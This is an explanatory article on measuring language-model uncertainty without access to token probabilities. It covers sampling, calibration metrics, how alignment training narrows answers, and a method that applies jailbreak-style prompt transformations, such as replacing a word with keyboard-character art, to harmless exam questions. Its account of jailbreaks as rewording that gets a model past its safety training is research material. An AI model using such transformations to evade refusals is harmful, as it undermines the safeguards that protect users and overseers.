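# Jailbreak-style prompt changes as a way to measure a language model's uncertainty

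## Background: confidence, sampling and jailbreaks

Uncertainty quantification for a language model means estimating the probability that each answer is right. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can base this estimate on the probability that comes with every word the model produces. Customers of closed commercial models usually can't see these probabilities, so they can do little to find out how far to trust an answer except ask the question again.

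With black-box access, a user can send text to a model and read its reply, but can't see the model's weights, the settings that govern how it picks words, or the probabilities of its tokens (the words and pieces of words it writes). Many of the main commercial models offer only this kind of access (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*), so users often have only black-box methods for estimating uncertainty. The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, though Wang and Zhang warn that the figure may reflect a learned style of talking more than anything about the answer. Most of the alternatives query the model repeatedly.

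### Asking the same question ten times

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the token probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question is asked ten times and the model answers A seven times, B twice and C once. Under repeated sampling, the model's answer is the most common one, A, and its confidence is A's share of the answers, 7/10 = 0.7. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence this way and uses repeating the same prompt as the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

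The share of the top answer leaves out how the other three answers fell. Shannon entropy puts that back in. With pᵢ for the share of answer i,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the split above, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. Entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten differ. A split of seven As and three Bs also has a confidence of 0.7, but its entropy is only 0.61 because the three minority answers are the same.

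Ten samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. The estimate moves in steps of 0.1, and if the model's real chance of answering A were 0.7, the share of A answers in a batch of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The method does not work with a single sample, because one answer always agrees with itself and the confidence is always 1.0.

Counting how often a model gives each answer is harder when the answers are sentences rather than letters, because different strings can mean the same thing, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" do. *Semantic entropy*, set out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), handles this by sampling several answers, grouping the ones that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that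 puts two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other, as judged by a second language model. The original formula adds up the probabilities of the sentences in each group. When a closed model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use each group's share of the samples instead, which they found works about as well. For multiple-choice questions, each letter is its own group, so semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of the letters.

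All these methods miss mistakes that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed theirs to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, under identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error. But a model that has learned a popular misconception will give it ten times out of ten, and the method will return a confidence of 1.0 and an entropy of zero.

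### What makes a confidence number good

A confidence estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers turn out right. The standard illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. As a formula, for every confidence level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

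A model is *overconfident* when its answers are correct less often than its confidence implies. Biéchy and colleagues found this in every model they tested, except at a few low confidence levels. One of their tasks was to guess the gender of the author of a synthetic Reddit post, which is often close to a coin flip. Confidence was above 0.9 for about 60% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 65% of those from GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. With ten samples, a confidence above 0.9 means all ten agreed.

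**Expected calibration error (ECE)** boils the mismatch down to one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 1.0 and 45 answers are right, a gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and 20 answers are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19. Because the model is overconfident in both bins, subtracting accuracy (0.65) from average confidence (0.84) gives the same result. This doesn't work if the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that ECE doesn't show which of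 the two a model is, because the formula takes absolute values. The choice of bins is usually somewhat arbitrary, but with ten samples there are so few possible confidence values that Biéchy and colleagues give each one its own bin.

**The Brier score** is a mean squared error. In the form that Wang and Zhang use, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

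Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at confidence 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09, and a wrong one receives 0.49. Another form compares the distribution of answers with the truth, option by option. It needs a fixed list of options, so it does not work for open-ended questions.

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** looks only at the probability that the estimate gave to the true answer:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(true answer)

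In the earlier example, ten samples gave seven As, two Bs and one C. The NLL is 0.36 if A is correct, 1.61 if B is correct and 2.30 if C is correct. If the correct answer is D, which was never sampled, the NLL is infinite. Biéchy and colleagues avoid this by replacing a probability of zero with 10⁻¹⁵, which caps the NLL at about 34.5. One such question in every hundred still adds 0.345 to the average, about as much as the whole average for a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.7 every time. Their NLL figures therefore depend mostly on how many questions never drew the right answer. They acknowledge this and base their conclusions mainly on ECE and the Brier score.

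**AUROC** uses only the order of the confidence values and ignores their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is the score expected from a random ranking. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, against 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

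These scores can give very different results. For example, suppose three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on right answers, 0.8 on wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The model that gives 0.7 to everything has a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero on ten pictures, seven of which show cats. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) observes that a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get the same result from any existing classifier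 by replacing its top probability on every item with its overall accuracy. The classifier's accuracy stays the same and its ECE drops to zero, but its confidence no longer distinguishes one case from another. The model in the bottom row of the table has the worst ECE of the three, yet anyone who checked only the answers with confidence 0.8 would find every mistake.

The Brier score and NLL are harder to game. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best score on average. But both can still improve when an overconfident model's confidence is lowered uniformly. Cutting every confidence from 1.0 to 0.7 improves the Brier score in the table from 0.30 to 0.21, even though it adds no information about which answers are wrong. Only AUROC is unchanged. So when a method makes an overconfident model less confident and its ECE and Brier score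 improve, the improvement could come from real information about individual questions or simply from lower confidence on all of them.

### Temperature

A model computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities like this:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten them and lower values sharpen them. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2, and roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The order of the candidates never changes. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it affects a final answer indirectly when that answer follows several thousand tokens of reasoning.

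Users of closed models often cannot raise the temperature, which seems the obvious way to make a model repeat itself less. Biéchy and colleagues report that the interface to GPT-5.6 Luna does not expose the setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

The same formula can also correct a trained model's confidence. Guo and colleagues showed that dividing a classifier's logits by a single T, fitted on questions with known answers, removes much of its overconfidence. A black-box user has no logits, but could use a set of questions with known answers to rescale the sample shares instead. This would bring the average confidence down to a sensible level, but it would not help with questions on which all ten samples agree. Any rescaling that depends only on the shares gives all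 of those questions the same new confidence, whether their answers are right or wrong. The user can tell them apart only if their samples differ.

### Base, reference and aligned models

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*. Developers then train it further to give answers that are preferred by people, correct, or safe, which makes it an *aligned model*. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also train *reasoning models* to write out intermediate steps before answering, and they rely heavily on reinforcement learning to do so.

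Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, the *reference model*, and a penalty usually keeps the trained model from drifting too far from it. Biéchy and colleagues describe the reference as typically the pre-trained model, but developers may first train the pre-trained model on examples of good answers and start reinforcement learning from the result. The distinction matters because Biéchy and colleagues argue that alignment training has removed useful variation from the model's answers, and that a prompt can restore some of it by moving the model's behaviour towards the reference.

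### Turning a jailbreak into a measurement

A jailbreak is a prompt reworked so that a model answers a request its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. The reworking changes the form of the request, such as its layout or phrasing, but keeps its meaning.

Biéchy and colleagues propose a method called Jailbreak for Uncertainty (J4U), which applies jailbreak transformations to harmless questions, such as exam questions. The user submits the same question several times, each time with a new random version of the transformation, and counts the answers as in repeated sampling. If the plain question gives ten As and the transformed versions give seven As, two Bs and a C, the estimated confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.7. The method only requires sending text to the model and reading its replies.

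Using jailbreaks to measure uncertainty rests on the idea that alignment training causes both refusals and repetitive answers. If it does, a prompt that weakens the training's effect on refusals might also weaken its effect on answers to ordinary questions. This is a conjecture about how models work, and the definition of a jailbreak does not guarantee it. Biéchy and colleagues believe they are the first to use jailbreaks to improve uncertainty estimates. The earlier research they cite on hostile prompts and confidence mostly studied how an attacker could make a model look more or less sure than it should.

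## How alignment training narrows a model's answers

J4U can help only if alignment training removed variation that was worth keeping. A few lines of algebra show why reinforcement learning should remove variation, but the amount it removes in practice differs greatly between models.

### The distribution that training aims for

Take one fixed question and let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, developers search for the π that maximises

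J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, where π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

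This problem has an exact solution, which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use to explain why aligned models repeat themselves:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* really is the best choice, put it into the definition of the divergence and rearrange. The objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

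The first term doesn't depend on π and the second is never above zero, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. At β = 0.25, A's factor is exp(4) ≈ 54.6, and B's and C's factors are 1. A's probability rises to 27.3 / (27.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.98.

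| | A | B | C | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 4% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 28% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 83% |
| β = 0.1 | >0.99 | <0.01 | <0.01 | >99% |

This narrowing doesn't depend on A being correct. If the reward had gone to B by mistake, B's probability would have risen from 0.30 to 0.96 at β = 0.25, and a user who asked ten times would usually get B every time.

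The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training can stop short of it. The reward also depends on the whole response, including its tone and layout, so assigning a reward to the answer alone is a simplification. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, has the same end point.

### Why the penalty does not prevent collapse

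In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that developers shouldn't trust the penalty to keep a model's answers varied, as they often do. With common settings, they argue, the correct solution to the problem that developers set is a model with mode collapse, which means that it puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. They therefore don't see collapse as a failure of the training algorithm.

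Their argument starts from the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

If the penalty weight β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(10), or about 22,000.

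If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays where the reference model had it, whatever the value of β. Ties are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and awards, say, 1 or 0. If the reference model gave one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the trained model will too.

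The formula predicts that training loses information only where the reward differs between answers. For example, if the reward concerns only politeness, and a right and a wrong answer are equally polite, their relative probabilities stay the same. Preserving these probabilities is rather good for measuring confidence, but bad for anyone who wants many different good solutions.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose also helps variety more than calibration. It raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. If A and B were both correct in the example above, adding β ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.13 to B's reward would make them equally likely. This wouldn't restore the probability that low-reward answers lost, which a confidence estimate also needs.

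*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer possible under the reference model keeps some probability. That's true, but the remaining probability can be too small for the answer to appear in ten samples. At β = 0.25, answer C keeps a probability of 0.7%, so the chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples is about 7%.

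*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only counteracts. This is mostly a difference of emphasis. As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, a model trained with no penalty can maximise its reward by always giving one top answer, even if others are just as good. A weak penalty prevents this but leaves the model close to it. Developers can't just raise β, because that would keep the model close to a less well-aligned reference.

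### How often ten answers become one

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to invent a random person 10,000 times. It named more than a tenth of the people Astrid. This narrowing is more worrying for uncertainty estimation when a factual question gets the same answer every time.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often a model gives similar answers every time it is asked the same question. Liu drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions, a share Liu calls the single-cluster rate.

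On questions where all the sampled answers fall into one group, every confidence is 1.0, so repeated sampling has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, so those probabilities contained a little information about errors that the samples did not. A user with only black-box access can't use that information. Collapse into one group isn't the whole problem on TruthfulQA, because entropy over the groups reached an AUROC of only 0.572 even on questions with more than one group of answers.

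The best evidence that alignment causes the repetition is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on the first 200 questions. The base model's answers all fell into a single group on two questions (1.0%), compared with 57 (28.5%) for the aligned version. The average number of groups, out of a possible ten, fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The base model's average isn't ideal either, since a model that almost never repeats itself on any question also gives little indication of which answers to trust.

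The headline rate depends heavily on how two answers are judged to be the same. Liu's main method compares wording, merging answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters. Grouping by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, raises the rate from 40% to 79%. On the 200-question subset, the wording method gives 28.5%, while testing whether two answers imply each other, as Farquhar and colleagues did, gives 6% to 9%. Liu argues that this test is too strict for long answers, because one answer often includes a detail that another leaves out.

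The single-cluster rate also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 tokens to 200. Oddly, the reported rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold for merging goes up from 0.3 to 0.5, though a stricter threshold should split groups and lower the rate. The gap between the base and aligned models deserves more trust than the 40%, because Liu measured it with one method throughout.

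### Some recipes do far less damage

Other aligned models had much lower rates than Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions, with 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. To find out which stage of training was responsible, Liu used two families of models whose intermediate versions are public. In both, developers first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then preference optimisation.

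| | Single-cluster rate | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After DPO and verifiable rewards (Tulu-3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr family, 4.0% is only eight questions and 1.5% is three, and the number of groups fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO. In the Tulu-3 family, the number of groups rose again after SFT. Both recipes used β = 0.1, so the strength of the penalty can't alone explain why one narrowed the answers more than the other. Under the closed-form solution, the amount of narrowing depends on the size of the reward differences relative to β, so the two recipes could still differ because they used different preference data.

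Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked at single tokens instead of whole answers. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 means the model has, in effect, two equally likely ways to continue at each step. Alignment training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2.

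No single training stage was responsible for the narrowing. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B, an open research model, by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a third model family, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or conventional reinforcement learning then lowered it to about 2.17.

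Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on whether a prompt could reverse the narrowing. When they let a small aligned model supply a word wherever a large base model was unsure, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. They take this as a sign that alignment mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already had. If so, a prompt could more plausibly steer it off them again. But when they replaced the start of the context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in base models as well as aligned ones, so more varied output after a strange prompt does not prove that the prompt undid any alignment.

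### What happens to calibration

A narrower distribution would do no harm if the model became equally more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They took a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and compared three set-ups: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template, the formatting that marks text as coming from a user or an assistant. "Instruction-tuned" here covers all the training after pre-training. These are the averages over the six models:

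| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Accuracy rose by less than five percentage points, while expected calibration error (ECE) more than tripled. Most of the increase in ECE came from alignment training, and only a little came from the chat template. ECE rose in all six models, but much less in Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.057 to 0.109) than in Gemma 3 4B (from 0.062 to 0.421).

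Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters instead of sampling answers. This makes little difference for a one-letter answer, because over many samples at temperature 1, the share that answer A approaches the probability of A. Their ECE covers all four options of each question, so it isn't comparable with an ECE computed only on the model's chosen answer.

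The largest body of evidence on open-ended questions comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. For each question they used repeated sampling, drawing 50 answers at temperature 1, which is more than most users would pay for. They then grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

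Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Pre-training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model were 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% accurate, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its favoured answers, and long training should make such an easy improvement. The argument applies only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't minimise a proper score over answers, so the theory doesn't predict that models will be calibrated after them. SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, and in a family of Mistral-7B models the SFT version stayed better calibrated than the DPO version.

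Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the reverse. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on example instructions and answers made its calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, a fairly uniform dataset generated by another language model. Subsequent reinforcement learning added no significant harm. That result calls for caution because their reinforcement learning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and the paper shows that LoRA protects calibration during fine-tuning. The harm from fine-tuning itself is harder to dismiss. The fine-tuning loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration on the training data, but three passes over a small synthetic dataset may teach a model little about how often it is right elsewhere.

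Nakkiran and colleagues also expect TruthfulQA, the benchmark Liu used, to be an exception to the theory, because a model's training text contains the misconceptions that the questions test. A base model may repeat a myth as confidently as its sources do. Liu's results show that alignment reduces the variety of answers on TruthfulQA, but they don't establish that the base model's variety was calibrated.

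### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models seem to be even narrower. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary aligned Llama models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to write long chains of reasoning. At every length they checked, the reasoning versions had a lower branching factor, so longer responses don't explain the difference. Liu cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the entropy of individual tokens but reduced the entropy of final answers. A model can word its reasoning differently each time and still reach the same answer.

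Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe how such training raises accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. The earlier example shows how this drop could happen. If C is the right answer to a new question and the model has wrongly learned to favour A, C's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.007 at β = 0.25, and the chance of seeing C at least once in ten attempts falls from 89% to 7%.

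Making reasoning models behave more like base models would not necessarily improve their calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through maths problems, the models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was only a weak plurality of their answers. If a model gives the right answer six times out of ten on every question, its most common answer is always right, so it has an accuracy of 100%, a confidence of 0.6 and an ECE of 0.4. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but overconfident on a harder set made up mainly of competition-style problems. Extra variation could improve calibration on the harder set, but it would worsen the underconfidence on the grade-school problems.

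## Why partly undoing alignment should improve calibration

Biéchy and colleagues justify their method with a theorem: if alignment training has made a model overconfident, moving it partway back towards its reference model lowers its expected calibration error (ECE). The proof starts from the closed-form solution, π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. The calculus is simple, so most doubts concern the assumptions.

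### The relaxation operator

Suppose training used a penalty strength β₂. A *relaxation operator* is a way j of rewriting a question x so that the trained model responds to j(x) exactly as a model trained with a larger penalty, β₁, would respond to x:

π_RL(· | j(x)) = π_β₁(· | x), with β₁ > β₂

Only the prompt changes. The model keeps its weights, and the user doesn't need to know the reward or either value of β.

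A larger β always brings the trained model closer to its reference. To see why, put the closed-form solution into the definition of the divergence:

D(β) = KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = E[R]/β − ln Z

Here E[R] is the average reward under π_β. As β rises, E[R] changes at the rate −Var(R)/β² and ln Z at the rate −E[R]/β². In the derivative of D, the terms containing E[R] cancel, which leaves

dD/dβ = −Var(R)/β³

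A variance is never negative, so the divergence falls as β rises. The only exception is when every answer has the same reward, in which case training had no effect.

### From divergence to calibration error

A model isn't better calibrated just because it is closer to its reference. To connect the two, Biéchy and colleagues assume that the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, so that

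ECE = average confidence − accuracy

With a large number of samples, the confidence on a question is the probability of the top answer. The probability of any answer y changes with β at the rate

dπ_β(y)/dβ = (π_β(y)/β²) · (E[R] − E[R | y])

In a reasoning model, many chains of reasoning can end in y, and E[R | y] is their average reward. If the average reward for reasoning that leads to the top answer is higher than the average for all reasoning, the last bracket is negative and raising β makes the top answer less likely. Biéchy and colleagues argue that this condition holds after aggressive training, where β is small compared with the differences in reward. The exponential factor then gives so much weight to the reasoning with the highest reward that its answer normally becomes the most likely one.

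Relaxation barely changes accuracy. With many samples, the majority vote almost always picks the model's most likely answer, so if relaxation doesn't change which answer that is, the model gets the same questions right as before. Because confidence falls while accuracy stays about the same, ECE falls too.

In the earlier example, the reference gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose a test consists of questions like this one, and A is the correct answer to 60% of them.

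| | Divergence from reference | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Relaxing from β = 0.25 to β = 1 removes about two thirds of the error. Returning fully to the reference model overshoots, because its confidence of 0.50 is too low. The theorem therefore applies only up to some limit β′, beyond which the model may no longer be overconfident. It also doesn't cover models that are underconfident from the start, as some are on grade-school maths.

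### When the top answer changes

The limit β′ also has to be low enough that the model's top answer stays the same. Suppose the reference model strongly prefers B, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the rewards are again 1, 0 and 0. The ratio of A's probability to B's is (0.2/0.7) · exp(1/β). This equals 1 when 1/β = ln 3.5, which gives β ≈ 0.80. The model's top answer changes from A to B as β rises past that value.

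| | A | B | ECE if A is right on 60% of questions and B on 30% | ECE if B is right on 60% and A on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If training was right to favour A, relaxing past the switch halves the accuracy, and the reference model ends up with a higher ECE than the model at β = 0.25. Confidence also moves the wrong way, rising from 0.47 at the switch to 0.70, because B's reward is below average and its probability therefore increases with β. If training had instead wrongly pushed the model away from B, the switch would correct the mistake and improve both accuracy and calibration.

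Biéchy and colleagues give a general estimate of the switching point as the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of how many times more probable the rival answer is than the top answer under the reference. If the top answer is more probable under the reference, as in the first example, no amount of relaxation makes the rival overtake it.

Every question has its own switching point, and a single β′ must stay below all of them. The proof therefore assumes that the gap between the top two answers stays above some minimum on every question. A benchmark of a thousand questions will usually contain a few near-ties, so the range the theorem covers could be tiny. But a few switches would hardly affect the average, and ECE could keep falling well outside that range.

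### The effect of taking only ten samples

The theorem guarantees a strict decrease in ECE only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With K samples and |Y| possible answers, it allows ECE to rise by an amount of order √(ln|Y| / K).

The extra term is there because repeated sampling overstates the probability of the top answer. A user doesn't know in advance which answer is most likely and takes whichever comes up most often, which biases its share upward. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers. The confidence should be 0.5, but ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and every other split gives a confidence of 0.6 or more. The average confidence is about 0.62 with ten samples and about 0.54 with a hundred.

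This bias almost disappears when one answer dominates, because the same answer is the most common in every batch. A relaxed model's answers are more spread out, so the bias is larger and can hide part of the improvement in calibration. The majority vote also becomes slightly less reliable. In the first example at β = 1, a vote over ten samples has about a 2% chance of choosing an answer other than A.

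With ten samples, √(ln|Y| / K) is 0.26 for two possible answers and 0.48 for ten. The formula omits a constant factor, but these values are about as large as the calibration errors that relaxation is supposed to reduce, so the theorem guarantees very little at the sample size Biéchy and colleagues use. Their actual results look better than the bound. On four model-dataset combinations, ECE and the Brier score fell steeply over the first few samples and improved little after about five.

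### Does any prompt do this?

The definition of a relaxation operator assumes that a suitable prompt exists, and the theorem doesn't show this. The requirement is also demanding, because the prompt must reproduce the whole distribution of a more lightly trained model, with the same β₁ on every question.

The definition, read literally, covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and jailbreak-style transformations can't satisfy it exactly. One of them replaces a word with a drawing of it made from keyboard characters. A model given this prompt may spend part of its reasoning working out the word, which it would have no reason to do with the plain question at any value of β. The match could still hold approximately for the final answers. Biéchy and colleagues acknowledge that relaxation "cannot be verified directly" and instead test two of its expected effects, more varied answers and more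 varied reasoning.

### Lower confidence is not the same as better information

The proof of the theorem uses only the facts that relaxation lowers confidence and leaves the top answers unchanged. Any other change with these two properties would reduce an overconfident model's ECE in the same way. In the first example, multiplying every confidence by 0.75 would lower 0.98 to about 0.74 and ECE to 0.14, almost the same result as relaxing to β = 1, and neither change would help a user identify which answers are wrong.

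There is a better argument for relaxation, which the theorem doesn't use. When the top answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, its probability p is related to its reference probability q by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + 1/β

Suppose the reference gives the top answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on another. At β = 0.1 both probabilities rise above 0.999, and ten samples will almost certainly all agree on both questions. At β = 1 the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.54, and ten samples are often enough to distinguish them. Relaxation makes the difference between the questions large enough to see in the samples, but it adds no new information because the questions were in the same order all along.

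Partly undoing alignment helps only if the reference model tends to be more confident on the questions that the aligned model gets right. Nakkiran and colleagues' results make that plausible for base models that answer directly. If the reference model's confidence has little to do with correctness, it will lower ECE without improving AUROC.

### Which reference?

The theory describes one round of training, with one reward and a fixed reference. Developers rarely train reasoning models this simply. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning.

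*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model for 10,400 steps, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, weighted at 0.001. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model being trained, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to where it started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same kind of reset because the penalty can otherwise grow until the model barely changes.

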